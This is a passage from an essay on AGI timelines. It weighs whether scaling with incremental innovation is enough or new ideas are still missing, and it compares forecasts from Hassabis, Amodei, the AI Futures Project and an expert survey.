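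Evolution produced human minds without anyone understanding how they work, so understanding isn't strictly necessary. But a blind search may take too much computation to be practical. Cotra estimates that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Training by backpropagation should need far less computation than random mutation, but nobody knows how much less for a complete mind.

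The progress of language models is more direct evidence. Nobody programmed them to learn from examples in a conversation, and the workspace-like structure in Claude also emerged in training. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But scale and better training have not helped every ability equally. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at reasoning about new problems but no better at storing long-term memories. To improve long-term memory storage, developers have to change how the system works, which may or may not require a deep discovery.

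Developers may also need only an outline of how the brain works. Demis Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate and co-founded DeepMind, gives the example of DQN, the company's first Atari program. According to Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, DQN's designers borrowed the idea of replaying past experience from the brain in 2013. The program worked, although neuroscientists still don't know how the brain chooses what to replay.

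### The case for a missing idea

Yann LeCun has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models. He thinks better models of cause and effect would let machines break a broad aim into steps. Ilya Sutskever has a different reason for doubting that scale is enough. According to Transformer, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that AI is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Lambert thinks Sutskever was in some ways early, because AI programming tools are only now starting to make good ideas more valuable than the skill to carry them out.

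Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right application of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. In his view, they have no goal in the world, so nothing in their experience shows whether they did the right thing. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson because language models depend heavily on human knowledge. Training language models with reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since it rewards them for solving problems. But that learning normally stops when the model is released, and Sutton wants systems to keep learning while they are in use.

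The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long held that scaling won't lead to AGI, and in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* he cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive as support. Altman bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on LSTMs. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman doesn't say that AGI depends on finding it. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs was a large saving in compute, and another saving of that size could bring human-level AI sooner even if existing methods would eventually have reached it.

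Marcus also points out that scaling hasn't produced AGI. That counts against people who promised it by now, but it doesn't show what a hundred times more compute would do. No leading company relies on compute alone, and each generation of models also uses new training methods. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a steady series of modest inventions will be enough for AGI.

### Hassabis's even odds

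In January 2026 Hassabis told Big Technology that, if pushed, he would side with those who think one or two big innovations are still needed. By the April interview, he thought it was "about 50-50" whether existing techniques would scale up with incremental innovation or there were "one or two big ideas left" to find. He was sure that today's methods would be part of the final system.

His list of unsolved problems includes continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and more consistent performance. He considers long context windows a brute-force substitute for memory because they also store what is unimportant or wrong. A context window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. He has also proposed a test that none of the seven candidates quite covers. DeepMind's AlphaGo found a Go move that surprised experts, but to pass this test a system would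 have to invent a game as good as Go from a general description. He allows that today's systems may not be missing anything, and that they might pass if a sufficiently creative person used them.

Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer over the same period. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February he expected AGI in five to eight years, or between 2031 and 2034. In April he said "2030 or something like this". When he became Alphabet's chief scientist in August, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

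If big ideas are still missing, AGI is unlikely by 2030 unless researchers find them unusually fast. By Gott's rule, a problem that has been open for 37 years has about a 10% chance of being solved in the next four (4/41). If there is a 50% chance that existing methods are enough, and nothing else stands in the way, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% + 50% × 10%, or 55%. Only five percentage points of that depend on solving the problem in time. Hassabis could reply that far more people and computers now work on these problems than in the past, and that AI needs only a working method, which may come long before an explanation of how the brain works.

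Dario Amodei expects much faster progress. At Davos in January, he predicted that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years (Fortune, 2026). That timetable leaves almost no time for a long search for missing algorithms.

### Two sets of forecasts

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. The group has since treated somewhat later dates as more likely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, models would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, in the second half of 2028, seven doublings after the 16 hours measured for Claude Mythos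 Preview in March 2026.

An extrapolation like this assumes that researchers will keep making the discoveries needed to sustain the trend, as they have so far, and doesn't account separately for finding a missing algorithm. Kokotajlo expects AI to help with these discoveries once it has automated programming. The weak point is that METR's tasks don't require a model to remember last month's work, so the time horizon could keep growing while a function needed for human-level AI remained missing.

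The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The two expert figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although medians from a group don't combine exactly.

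The panel's definition explains part of the gap between the forecasts. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one missing function could delay the date by decades. The automation of programming, which comes first in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, requires ability in only one field. Because the survey doesn't ask the panel to date each missing algorithm separately, it's impossible to tell from the answers whether forecasters expect a long search for new ideas or slow progress with existing ones.

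The institute has also found that the median expert seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late a date. This finding is weaker evidence about the missing functions, because few benchmarks measure whether a system can learn a job over several months.
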